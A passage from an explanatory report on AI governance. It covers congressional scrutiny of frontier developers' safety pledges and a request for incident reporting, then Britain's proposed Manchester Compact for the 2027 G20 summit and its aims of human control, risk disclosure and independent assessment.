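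In *AI After The Midterms* (2026), Jones Walker expects the new congressional majorities to look into the voluntary review of frontier models before release, and warns that companies that make public safety commitments could face questions about them. House Democrats had already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review. That request goes further than the accord, but the incidents of 2026 explain it at least as well as any pledge does.

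### The proposed G20 agreement

Britain's current plans suggest that its government does not think the earlier summits solved the problem. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI was near a "tipping point", and proposed a Manchester Compact for leaders to agree at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four aims for the compact: to keep humans in control of AI systems, make developers disclose risks and report incidents, let independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks, and ensure that the public benefits. The Associated Press reported that Burnham wants world leaders to ratify the result.

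The second and third aims resemble parts of the Seoul pledge, but that doesn't show that Seoul led to the plan. Burnham gave other reasons, including the possibility that AI will soon develop itself with little human involvement and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that the government believes attackers carried out with AI tools. The earlier summits probably made the plan easier to pursue, because they left Britain with UK AISI, which is due to publish proposed technical standards for the talks. Britain founded this testing institute when it hosted the first summit and still uses it, which is some evidence against the concern that governments would rely on the pledges and spend less on testing.

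The compact could itself create false security if leaders announce safeguards that no one can enforce, and its published outline contains no penalties. Because the summit is still a year away, researchers could survey officials, legislators and companies that buy AI beforehand, which they did not do before Bletchley and Seoul. They could ask how much risk these people see, which laws they support and how much they spend on checking models, then ask the same people again after Manchester.
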